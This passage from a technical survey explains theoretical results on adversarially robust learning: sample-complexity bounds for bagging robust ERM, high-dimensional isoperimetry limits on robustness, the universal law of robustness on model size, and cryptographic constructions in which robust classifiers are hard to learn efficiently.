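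A fixed majority rule is too crude for this second case because it discards how close each vote was. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore take the share of classifiers that vote "positive" and average it over several votes, each by classifiers trained on a different-length initial stretch of the data. They then use held-out examples to choose how large this average must be for the learner to answer "positive".

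No learner can guarantee rates more than a constant factor better than these for every perturbation set. When the perturbation set contains only the original input, robust learning is the same as ordinary learning, so the known lower bounds for ordinary learning apply.

### The proof by counting

Suppose a perfectly robust classifier exists, and run RERM on each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ training examples. Each resulting classifier is right on every allowed perturbation of every example in its subset, because RERM finds a classifier with that property when one exists. For each example $i$, let only the classifiers from subsets without it vote. Call the example hard if this vote is wrong on some allowed perturbation $z_i$, and let $q$ be the number of hard examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that $q$ is at most $60v$, however large $n$ is.

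1. Many subsets produce many errors. For each hard example $i$, half of all subsets leave it out, and at least half of those give a classifier that is wrong at $z_i$. At least a quarter of all subsets are therefore wrong at $z_i$, so the average classifier is wrong on at least $q/4$ of the $q$ fooling perturbations. For the average to be this high, at least one sixteenth of the subsets must be wrong on $q/5$ of them or more.

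2. There are few possible patterns of errors. Record for each classifier which of the $q$ perturbations it gets wrong. In principle there are $2^q$ such patterns, but a standard result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, implies that a class of VC dimension $v$ can produce at most $(eq/v)^v$ of them once $q$ is at least $v$. Some single pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least a fraction $\tfrac{1}{16}(v/eq)^v$ of all subsets.

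3. No such pattern can be common. A subset that contains example $i$ gives a classifier that is right at $z_i$. A pattern with $q/5$ or more errors can thus come only from subsets that leave out all the examples concerned, and at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets do.

Steps 2 and 3 are compatible only if

$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^v.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only as a power of $q$, and at $q=60v$ the left side is already larger.

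This limit on hard examples also bounds the expected robust error on a new input. The new input and the $n$ training examples are independent, and each of the $n+1$ is equally likely to be the one left out of training, so a vote trained on $n$ examples has an expected robust error of at most $60v/(n+1)$. For $v=10$, about 60,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%. The size of the perturbation sets doesn't matter, because the count includes only one fooling perturbation per hard example.

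### The cost in training runs

The number of RERM runs depends on the dual VC dimension, though the data requirement no longer does. A vote over all subsets is impossible to compute, since even 100 examples have about $10^{30}$ subsets. A random selection of subsets can replace the full vote only if it gives the same outcome at every input the adversary might choose, and the dual VC dimension determines how large that selection has to be.

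The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. The VC dimension, $v$, is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The dual VC dimension is the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. For linear classifiers, it is about $v$. For networks whose units switch fully on or off, it is at most polynomial in $v$. In the worst case, it is $2^{v+1}-1$.

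Montasser proved that a number of RERM runs proportional to $v^*$, plus a term for the desired confidence, is always enough. He also proved that some classes need at least $v^*$ runs. For every VC dimension $v$ and every number of training examples, there is a problem with $v^*=2^{v+1}-1$ on which fewer than $v^*$ runs leave a robust error above 20% at least a third of the time, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. This lower bound is 2,047 runs at $v=10$ and about 2.1 million at $v=20$. By contrast, a vote of three classifiers achieves the optimal rate in ordinary learning.

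In the proof, the robust classifier belongs to a class so large that many candidates still fit the training data, and a learner with too few runs will almost never receive the right one. For any collection of fewer than $v^*$ returned classifiers, there are also two inputs that the robust classifier labels differently, one positive and one negative, but that each returned classifier labels the same. The learner can't tell which input is positive, so its answers on this pair are wrong about half the time, however it combines the returned classifiers.

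The lower bound applies to learners that access the class only through the output of RERM, so a learner with other access might need fewer runs. Bagging is also easy to parallelize, unlike the 2019 boosting method, because no run depends on the result of another. But every run requires RERM to be feasible, and for some tasks finding any robust classifier is computationally intractable.

### How this fits with the √d gap

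The gap that Schmidt and colleagues proved for two Gaussian clouds may seem to contradict a theorem that robustness costs nothing extra, but the two results make different comparisons. The Gaussian result compares ordinary and robust learning on the same distribution. The PAC results compare the hardest distribution for ordinary learning with the hardest for robust learning, and these can be different distributions. For linear classifiers, with the target error and the perturbation size fixed, the requirements are:

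| | Two Gaussian clouds | Hardest distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate classifier | 1 example | order of $d$ examples |
| Robust classifier | order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithm | order of $d$ examples |

The VC dimension of linear classifiers limits the number of examples needed to order $d$ for both ordinary and robust learning. The Gaussian task is far below this bound without an adversary and still well below it with one. On the separated data of Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, ordinary error falls as $1/n$ but robust error can be as high as $d/n$, so robust learning reaches the bound. Robustness can therefore multiply the number of examples a single task needs by a factor of order $d$, even though the worst-case requirement doesn't rise.

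For linear classifiers, this ceiling holds without a vote. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, counted a classifier as wrong on any input the adversary could push across its boundary. They then calculated the largest number of inputs on which such classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. If the adversary can move inputs only a limited distance, that number is still $d+1$, so a single run of RERM has the ordinary kind of guarantee. The number falls by one for each independent direction in which the adversary can move inputs arbitrarily far, because a robust classifier has to ignore that direction.

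Robust error can still be high when learning requires little data, because PAC guarantees are relative to the best robust error in the class. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme example where the class contains every possible classifier and the adversary may replace any input with any other. No number of examples can then guarantee ordinary learning, because the VC dimension is infinite. Robust learning is trivial, because no classifier can do better than one that always gives the same answer, and if one label is always correct, a single example reveals it. But on a task with two equally common labels, the best robust error is 50%.

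### Limits on the data requirement for realistic tasks

Bubeck and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that lack of data is unlikely to be the main obstacle to robustness. They restricted the distributions that might have produced the data instead of the class of classifiers. Suppose that there are $N$ candidate distributions and that each has a classifier with robust error at most $\rho$. RERM over these $N$ classifiers then finds one with robust error at most $\rho+\gamma$ from about

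$$\frac{\rho+\gamma}{\gamma^2}\,\log N$$

examples. A classifier with a high robust error soon gives itself away on a random sample, and because of the logarithm, doubling the number of candidates adds only a fixed number of examples. The two-cloud task has essentially $2^d$ candidates, one for each combination of signs in the hidden vector. This general method therefore needs on the order of $d$ examples, which is more than averaging needs but still not exponential.

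Bubeck and colleagues extended the argument to data that a generative neural network could approximate, which is a more plausible assumption for photographs. If a network with $M$ weights and $L$ layers can approximate each class's distribution, and a robust classifier exists, the number of examples needed grows with $M$ times $L$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the target error. The learned classifier is robust to somewhat smaller perturbations than the best classifier could withstand. With 10 million weights and 20 layers, $M$ times $L$ is 200 million, so a "moderate" requirement, meaning a polynomial one, can still be large. The method may also need exponential time, because it searches all the candidates.

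### Why one adversarially trained network is not covered

Robustness therefore doesn't inherently need more data in the worst case, although it does on particular tasks. If a class of finite VC dimension contains a robust classifier, a finite dataset is enough to find one that is almost as robust, and the size of that dataset doesn't depend on how many perturbations the adversary can choose from. This weakens the case for world 3, in which models are fragile because robustness needs a prohibitive amount of data.

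For large neural networks, however, the upper bound is too high to be very useful in practice. These networks often have more parameters than training examples, and their VC dimension can be larger still, so such bounds can't explain why the networks classify ordinary photographs well. Presumably they succeed because photographs are much easier than the worst case. An adversary could remove some of that advantage, as in the two-cloud task, and the new theorems don't limit how much.

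The learner in these theorems also differs from the one that developers use. Adversarial training is a proper learner, because the network it produces belongs to the class defined by the architecture, and it only approximates RERM. Montasser and colleagues proved that this kind of learner can fail, but left open whether it does so on the classes defined by realistic architectures. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that, in experiments, continued adversarial training can reduce the robust loss on the training set while making robustness on new inputs worse. This overfitting fits the theory but could have other causes.

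A single classifier could still succeed if the class contained good substitutes for majority votes. Hanneke and Shaeiri measure this with the projection number, the smallest $k$ such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some classifier in the class agrees with the collection's majority vote wherever fewer than one in $k$ of the collection disagree with that vote. When the projection number is finite and a perfectly robust classifier exists, a proper learner needs on the order of $k\,v\log k/\eta$ examples, so the penalty for using a single classifier is small when $k$ is small.

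Adding parameters might achieve something similar, because a sufficiently large network can contain many smaller ones and a final layer that counts their votes. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging and extra parameters may be related ways of supplying the capacity that robustness needs, but they haven't formally shown that the two are equivalent. Training the larger network adversarially is again an approximation of RERM, now over a larger class, and the theorems don't imply that the trained network will compute such a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose testing whether votes of adversarially trained networks generalize more robustly. A vote of 100 networks would take about 100 adversarial training runs, each on roughly half the data, and about 100 times as much inference compute per answer.

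## What high-dimensional geometry implies for error rates and model size

Even the most robust classifier in a model class may be easy to fool. When inputs are spread out over many dimensions, a classifier's error rate on unperturbed inputs limits how robust it can be, no matter how large the model and its training set are. The same geometry also sets a minimum size for models that fit noisy training data smoothly.

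### How far away the nearest error can be

Suppose that an input has $d$ coordinates, each an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its length is then about $\sqrt d$, or 55 for $d = 3{,}072$. Suppose that a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of such inputs wrong. Its errors could, for example, be all the inputs whose first coordinate exceeds some threshold. If $\mu$ is 1%, the threshold is about 2.3, since a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 2.3 about 1% of the time. The median input has a first coordinate of 0, so an adversary can turn it into an error by increasing that coordinate by about 2.3 and leaving the other 3,071 unchanged. This moves the input by only about 4% of its length.

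No other arrangement of the errors does better at keeping them away from typical inputs. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which mathematicians proved in the mid-1970s. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. If errors have probability $\mu$, then

$$\Pr\big[\text{an error lies within distance } r \text{ of the input}\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + r\big).$$

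The right side reaches one half at $r = -\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so at least half of all inputs lie within $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ standard deviations of an error. Many other high-dimensional distributions also satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that almost every point lies near any set of non-negligible probability.

| Standard error | Distance that reaches an error from half of inputs | Distance that reaches an error from 99% of inputs | First distance as a share of input length ($d = 3{,}072$) |
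|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 4.7 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 6.7% |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 | 7.1 | 8.6% |

Cutting the error ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance. For small $\mu$ the distance grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mu)}$, so each further tenfold cut in error adds less distance than the one before. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the standard error, as in the invented example earlier, doubling the distance from 2.3 would take about 13 tenfold increases. At higher resolution, the distance is a smaller fraction of the input's length. With 150,528 coordinates, a typical input has length 388, and 2.3 is 0.6% of that.

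This limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, but it does apply to one with a very low error rate, because the inequality depends only on how probable errors are and not on where they occur.

### Spheres, generated pictures and cubes

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) introduced this argument to the study of adversarial examples in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Even so, an attack that could only move points along their own sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. If one point in 10 million were an error, the largest average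 distance to the nearest error that geometry allows would be about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three architectures, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit for that rate.

A classifier can be robust on the spheres, since a boundary at radius 1.15 separates them perfectly and leaves a margin on both sides. The limit applies to any classifier that makes some errors, as the trained networks did. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution, based on distances between examples. Two random points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and about 1.84 apart on the outer one, and a small perturbation barely changes these distances.

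Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, extended the argument to images from a generator, a neural network that turns random Gaussian vectors into images. They assumed that the generator is smooth, so that moving the vector by $r$ changes the image by at most $Lr$. If no class makes up more than half of the images, a change of size $2L$ can alter any classifier's answer on more than 80% of them. This limit applies even to a perfect classifier, because it depends on the distance to the other classes, which together make up at least half of all images, instead of the distance to an error. It would also apply to people, so Fawzi and colleagues pointed out that if human vision withstands small changes, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input can describe natural images.

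Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result, again covering perfect classifiers, for images whose pixel values fill a cube from 0 to 1. The strength of their guarantee depends on how evenly a class is spread. Let $U$ be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere, where an even spread over the whole cube has $U = 1$. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the share of images that it gets wrong or that an adversary can push into another class by moving them a distance $\varepsilon$ is at least

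$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

With $U = 1$, a distance of 1 is enough for more than 99% of images, although the cube's diagonal is 55 units long in 3,072 dimensions. But if the adversary can change pixel values by 8 of 255 brightness levels on average, the guarantee disappears once $U$ exceeds about 150,000. A class spread evenly over less than 1/150,000 of the cube has a $U$ that large. Photographs surely occupy a far smaller share, since nearly every random setting of the pixels looks like noise.

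Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended these results to any sufficiently concentrated distribution, for a classifier with some standard error, although the general proof gives worse constants. It also covers an adversary who completely replaces a few components of an input. If the input has $n$ independent components, replacing on the order of $\sqrt n$ of them is enough. For uniformly distributed images with 3,072 values, an inequality that Shafahi and colleagues use implies that replacing 128 values turns at least half of the inputs into errors for a classifier with 1% standard error. Words in a sentence are far from independent, so these bounds don't carry over directly to prompts.

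### Whether photographs satisfy the assumptions

The main objection to these theorems is that photographs are not distributed like Gaussian noise. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that in arguments of this kind, most points of a class lie near its boundary, and that the arguments fail if natural images lie well inside it. Dimension alone also predicts robustness poorly. Shafahi and colleagues compared handwritten digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values. The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, presumably because they vary in more independent ways.

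In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for sets of images that a classifier could get wrong while few other images lie close to them. On CIFAR-10 they found a set that contains 14% of the images and grows to only 29% when an adversary may change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a similar error on unaltered images, but its robust error was just over 50%, so isoperimetry can't explain most of its fragility. On handwritten digits, the best set grew to 8% and the network's robust error was 11%, so the network was already close to the best result of the search. These sets only show that geometry allows a more robust classifier, which could still be difficult or even infeasible to find.

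Fawzi and colleagues found a similar gap with generated pictures that resemble CIFAR-10. Their bound implies that an adversary can fool any classifier on a quarter of the pictures with changes of 10% of a picture's norm. An adversarially trained network failed with changes of 0.2%, 50 times smaller, and ordinary networks failed with changes of about 0.02%.

Raising the resolution of photographs appears to make them less like the distributions in the theorems, but easier to attack. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares the same photographs at several resolutions, so the dimension changes while the content stays fixed. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space of possible images. Pal and colleagues had earlier proved that this kind of shrinkage is necessary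 for robustness, so the photographs were getting closer to the case where a robust classifier might exist. But attacks needed ever smaller changes, even against networks built or trained to be more robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

Adding Gaussian noise to a single picture produces copies that follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, so the isoperimetric inequality applies to them without any assumption about photographs. If a classifier errs on 1% of copies with noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel value, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, even though the noise itself moved a typical copy by 5.5. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested five models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that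 the distances to the nearest error were close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased these distances mainly by reducing errors on noisy images.

The inequality applies only to the noisy copies, not to the original picture. But for most original pictures, the nearest error was also about as far away as it would be if the boundary were flat. That flat-boundary distance is again $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ times the standard deviation of the noise. This makes robustness to small changes hard to achieve for any model that still makes occasional mistakes in heavy noise. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 images until it classified 99.9% of its training images correctly, but its accuracy on new images with the same noise was only 77.5%.

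### The universal law of robustness

Isoperimetry also relates robustness to the number of parameters. The relevant measure is a model's Lipschitz constant $L$, the most its output can change per unit change of its input. A small constant guarantees some robustness. For example, if a model answers according to the sign of its output and the output is 0.5, no input change smaller than $0.5/L$ can reverse the answer. A large constant weakens this guarantee but does not prove that the model is fragile, since the output might change rapidly only where no inputs occur.

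In Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, the question is how small $L$ can be for a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ training examples. They assume that the inputs have $d$ coordinates, a typical length of about 1 and an isoperimetric distribution, or a mixture of several. They also assume that the labels contain noise, meaning some variation that nobody could predict from the input. Mislabeled pictures are one source of it. If the model's training error is below the noise level by a fixed margin, it has memorized part of the noise, and with high probability

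$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. With about $n$ parameters, enough to fit the data, the Lipschitz constant must be of order $\sqrt d$. A smooth fit, with a constant that doesn't grow with $d$, needs about $nd$ parameters.

The proof counts the functions a model can represent. Consider one fixed function with a small Lipschitz constant and labels that are randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Isoperimetry makes a smooth function nearly constant over most inputs, so it can't be close to $+1$ on many of them and close to $-1$ on many others. The probability that it matches all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms. The probability that any of them matches is therefore at most about

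$$e^{\,p - nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law. The count doesn't depend on the architecture, although it requires that the weights are not extremely large. Training a large model and then compressing it into a smaller one doesn't avoid the law either, unless the large model is exponentially large.

The ratio of data to parameters matters more than model size. If developers increase $n$ and $p$ in the same proportion, the lower limit on $L$ does not change. The law also does not apply to a model whose training error never falls below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as a way to avoid the law, and a model trained on so much data that it never memorizes individual labels would avoid it too.

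### How many parameters real data would need

Putting raw pixel counts into the formula gives very large numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about $1.5\times10^8$. The usual ImageNet training set, with 1.28 million images at 224×224 pixels and three colours, has an $nd$ of about $1.9\times10^{11}$.

These figures are probably much too high, because raw pixel counts overstate the dimension, as they do for the $\sqrt d$ gap. If the images lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions, the surface's dimension may be the one that matters. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law provably holds with this smaller dimension for some suitably curved surfaces, and they hope something similar is true of real images. They cite published estimates of the effective dimension that are slightly above 10 for MNIST's handwritten digits and about 40 for ImageNet.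 These estimates may not be the right ones for isoperimetry, because a smaller surface behaves as if it had more dimensions. For example, a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius $r$ behaves like a unit sphere with $d/r^2$ dimensions.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke counted 14 million images and assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. They estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained ImageNet networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small, but called the calculation highly speculative. With an effective dimension of 40 and the usual training set, the same formula gives only 51 million parameters, which those networks already exceeded.

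Without isoperimetry, the required number of parameters could be lower still. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved that for any distribution of inputs within a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. This weaker bound does not rule out a smooth fit with about $n$ parameters. The table shows how widely the three calculations differ, ignoring constants. Its middle column uses 40 dimensions throughout for comparison.

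| Training set | Any distribution ($n$) | Effective dimension of 40 ($40n$) | Raw pixel values ($nd$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 2.4 million | 47 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 2 million | 150 million |
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 51 million | 190 billion |

Wu and colleagues note that models with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, which suggests the law's raw estimate is too high by a factor of 100 or more. Scaling experiments with image classifiers can test whether more parameters improve robustness, but the law doesn't reliably predict how many are needed.

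Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on $L$ that holds for any number of parameters. Among $n$ points in a bounded region of $d$ dimensions, neighbours are at most about $n^{-1/d}$ apart. If noise gives two neighbours different labels, a model that fits both must change quickly between them, so $L$ must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$. The bound hardly matters for raw images, because even a trillion examples in 3,072 dimensions give $n^{1/d} \approx 1.01$. With an effective dimension of 15, the same number of examples would give about 6. More data does harm here only because the model memorizes the noise, but a model that averages over the noise can still benefit from more data, as in the two-cloud task.

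### From smooth fits to robustness on new inputs

The universal law concerns how a model fits its training data, whereas robust error is measured on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke illustrate the difference with a model that needs only about $nd$ parameters. It stores every training input with its label and outputs that label at the stored input, and its output fades smoothly to zero within a distance of 1. This model is smooth and fits the training data perfectly. But random inputs in high dimensions are more than 1 apart, so it outputs zero for almost every new input, regardless of the correct label.

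More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two notions. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, $R$ the model's ordinary training loss, and $\varepsilon$ the distance the adversary can move an input. With squared loss, the robust training loss is at most $(\sqrt R + L\varepsilon)^2$, because the output can move by at most $L\varepsilon$. On new inputs, no model can have an expected loss below $\sigma^2$. The gap between robust loss on new data and robust loss on the training data is therefore at least

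$$\sigma^2 - (\sqrt R + L\varepsilon)^2.$$

For example, if the noise level is 0.04, the training loss is 0.01 and $L\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the robust loss is at most 0.0225 on the training set but at least 0.04 on new data. A smooth model that memorizes noise is therefore less robust on new data than its training examples suggest. More and colleagues use this gap to derive the same $n^{1/d}$ growth that Wu and colleagues found. For functions with a small loss, their bound also depends on how far the adversary can move an input and on how small the loss is. Das and colleagues extend laws of this type from squared loss to losses common in classification.

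### Why enough parameters may not be sufficient

Having room for a robust solution doesn't mean that training will find it. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple network for the two spheres whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the rotated input. The network is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ lies between 0.59 and 1. A random input spreads its length almost evenly over all 500 directions, so its classification depends mostly on the average of the $\alpha_i$. The network can therefore be extremely accurate while most of the individual values are wrong, and an adversary can exploit this by moving the input towards a direction with a wrong value.

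This network found a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data. When trained on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its $\alpha_i$ were wrong. Gilmer and colleagues also continued training a network that started at a perfect solution. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Training had moved the network away from a robust solution because higher confidence on average inputs lowered the loss.

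Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that gradient training can produce a non-robust network even when a robust one fits the same training data. They studied networks with one hidden layer and ordinary gradient training, which favours solutions that separate the training examples by a large margin relative to the size of the weights. In the cases they analysed, every such solution was vulnerable to small perturbations. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, also proved that when data forms clusters in nearly perpendicular directions, gradient training finds networks that classify new inputs accurately but are vulnerable to small perturbations, and adding parameters doesn't prevent this.

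A linear classifier shows how such a solution can be accurate and fragile. Suppose there are $k$ clusters, each labelled positive or negative, with orthogonal centres of length $\sqrt d$. Adding the positive centres and subtracting the negative ones gives a weight vector of length $\sqrt{kd}$. It classifies every centre correctly with a score of $d$ or $-d$, but each centre is only $d/\sqrt{kd} = \sqrt{d/k}$ from the boundary. A classifier that picks the nearest centre tolerates shifts of up to $\sqrt{d/2}$, which is about seven times as far with 100 clusters. Because the linear classifier's weight vector combines all the clusters, an adversary can use the same small shift against every positive input.

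These theorems cover ordinary training of shallow networks, so they don't rule out adversarial training finding the robust solution. They show that adding parameters alone may not change the outcome, because the robust solution already existed without the extra parameters.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that, for some tasks with well-separated classes, low robust error requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the input dimension. This can happen even when a linear classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. A moderately large network can still be robust on the training examples, so robustness there doesn't show that it will be robust on new inputs. If the data lies on a surface with $k$ dimensions, a network whose size is exponential in $k$ is enough, which is much smaller when $k$ is small. But at an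 effective dimension of 40, even a size of $2^k$ would mean about a trillion parameters. The lower bound comes from specially constructed tasks, and nobody has shown that recognizing photographs is one of them.

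## When learning a robust classifier is computationally hard

On some tasks built from cryptography, no efficient (polynomial-time) method, gradient-based or otherwise, can find a robust classifier, even though one exists and a modest dataset is enough to determine it. Cryptographic functions hide patterns from anyone who lacks the key, and a robust classifier can be hidden in the same way.

### A label that the adversary can erase

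The simplest construction is in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018). A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. Suppose a generator turns 500 random bits into 1,000. One class consists of this generator's outputs, and the other consists of strings of 1,000 truly random bits. Each input starts with an extra bit, which is 0 for the pseudorandom class and 1 for the random class.

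Without an adversary the task is trivial, because the first bit gives away the label.

With unlimited computation, robust classification is easy too. The generator has at most $2^{500}$ outputs, scattered among $2^{1000}$ possible strings. A classifier can ignore the first bit and answer "pseudorandom" whenever the rest is within 50 bit flips of some output. An adversary who may flip 50 bits then never fools it on a pseudorandom input. On a random input, the adversary can succeed only if the input lies within 100 flips of an output. At most about $2^{469}$ strings are that close to any one output, so the share of vulnerable random inputs is at most

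$$\frac{2^{500}\cdot 2^{469}}{2^{1000}} = 2^{-31},$$

which is less than one in a billion.

An efficient classifier can't do this. The adversary sets the first bit of every input to 0, so the classifier has to use the other 1,000 bits to tell the classes apart. If it did noticeably better than guessing, it would distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which by definition no efficient test can do. The attack changes at most one bit and doesn't depend on the classifier.

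In this version, even someone who has the generator's program can't classify attacked inputs efficiently, so training has no efficient robust classifier to find. To make learning the only obstacle, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its outputs easy to recognize. A key of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so RERM needs only on the order of $k$ examples to identify a good classifier, but searching for it is hard. If a learner can only try keys one by one, a tenfold increase in training compute lets it handle a key about 3.3 bits longer.

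Their generator, Blum–Blum–Shub, repeatedly squares a number modulo $N$, where $N$ is the product of two large secret primes. It outputs one bit of each result and, in the version with a trapdoor, one of the numbers in full. Someone who knows the primes can take square roots, reconstruct the sequence and check every bit. The output looks random to anyone else, assuming it is hard to decide whether a number is a square modulo $N$ (the quadratic residuosity assumption).

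### What gradient-based training cannot find

A few months earlier, Bubeck and colleagues had proved a hardness result that needs no cryptographic assumption but applies only to learners that use statistical queries. Such a learner submits a function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and receives its average over each class, with an error of at most $\tau$. It has no access to individual examples. A learner with ordinary data can simulate $T$ such queries using about $T/\tau^2$ examples.

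Gradient descent fits this description because each component of the gradient is an average over the training examples of a quantity that depends on one example and the current parameters. Adversarial training also fits, because the worst perturbation of an example depends only on that example and the current parameters. Logistic regression and support vector machines fit as well.

In the hard task, the two classes differ only along a few hidden directions of a high-dimensional space. In every other direction, both follow the same Gaussian distribution. Along the hidden directions they concentrate on different values, but simple averages don't reveal the difference. For example, suppose one variable equals $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and another equals $-\sqrt3$, $0$ or $\sqrt3$ with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. They have no values in common, but both have mean 0, variance 1 and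 third moment 0, the same as a standard Gaussian variable. Variables that take more values can match more moments. Bubeck and colleagues used pairs of this kind, slightly blurred, along each hidden direction.

Anyone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes by a wide margin. A learner who doesn't know them faces exponentially many candidate sets of directions. For nearly all of these, a given query returns almost the same average as it would on pure Gaussian noise, so each query rules out only a tiny fraction of the candidates. Bubeck and colleagues added one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other, to make the task easy without an adversary.

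In $d$ dimensions, where inputs have a typical length of about $\sqrt d$, the resulting task has these properties:

- A learner can find an accurate linear classifier in polynomial time.
- On the order of $d$ examples determine a classifier that withstands perturbations of any chosen constant size.
- A learner that uses statistical queries needs at least $2^{d^c}$ of them, for some constant $c>0$, to withstand any perturbation larger than $\rho$. This holds even if the error in each answer is exponentially small in a power of $d$.

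The computational gap between ordinary and robust learning is thus exponential, while the gap in the two-cloud task was in the amount of data needed and was only about $\sqrt d$. This result also differs from Montasser's lower bound on the number of RERM runs, which assumes that each run is feasible.

The theorem doesn't cover some methods, such as nearest-neighbour classification, which compares individual examples, and Gaussian elimination, which solves equations exactly. Bubeck and colleagues believed that their task was hard for these methods too, but couldn't prove it. The perturbations are also small compared with the inputs, since the construction allows a robustness radius of almost $\sqrt{\log d}$ and the inputs have length $\sqrt d$.

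### Large perturbations from a weaker assumption

The trapdoor generator may not remove this last limitation. Its outputs are so sparse that a classifier with unlimited computation can tolerate changes to a fixed fraction of the bits, but Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that the secret primes only help to recognize an intact output. If the adversary has flipped some bits, a classifier could try undoing every possible combination of flips. For a 1,000-bit string, this takes 1,000 attempts for one flip and about $10^{23}$ for ten. Whether the primes allow a faster method is an open problem in number theory, so the task may have no efficient classifier that withstands large perturbations.

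An error-correcting code solves this problem. It stores a message with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover it after an adversary has flipped some of the bits. Degwekar and colleagues combined such a code with a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which returns one bit for each string $x$. Without the key $k$, no efficient algorithm can predict that bit for a new $x$, even after seeing many other values of the function. The two classes are

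$$D_0:\ \big(0,\ \text{Encode}(x, F_k(x))\big), \qquad D_1:\ \big(1,\ \text{Encode}(x, 1-F_k(x))\big).$$

The first bit again reveals the label. A robust classifier that contains the key ignores this bit, decodes the rest to recover $x$ and the bit stored with it, and compares that bit with $F_k(x)$. It runs efficiently and works even if the adversary flips an eighth of the encoded bits. A learner without the key can also recover $x$ and the stored bit, but once the adversary sets the first bit to 0, the learner would have to predict $F_k(x)$ for a string it has never seen.

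This result requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Their existence is the minimal assumption of modern cryptography, and any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom function.

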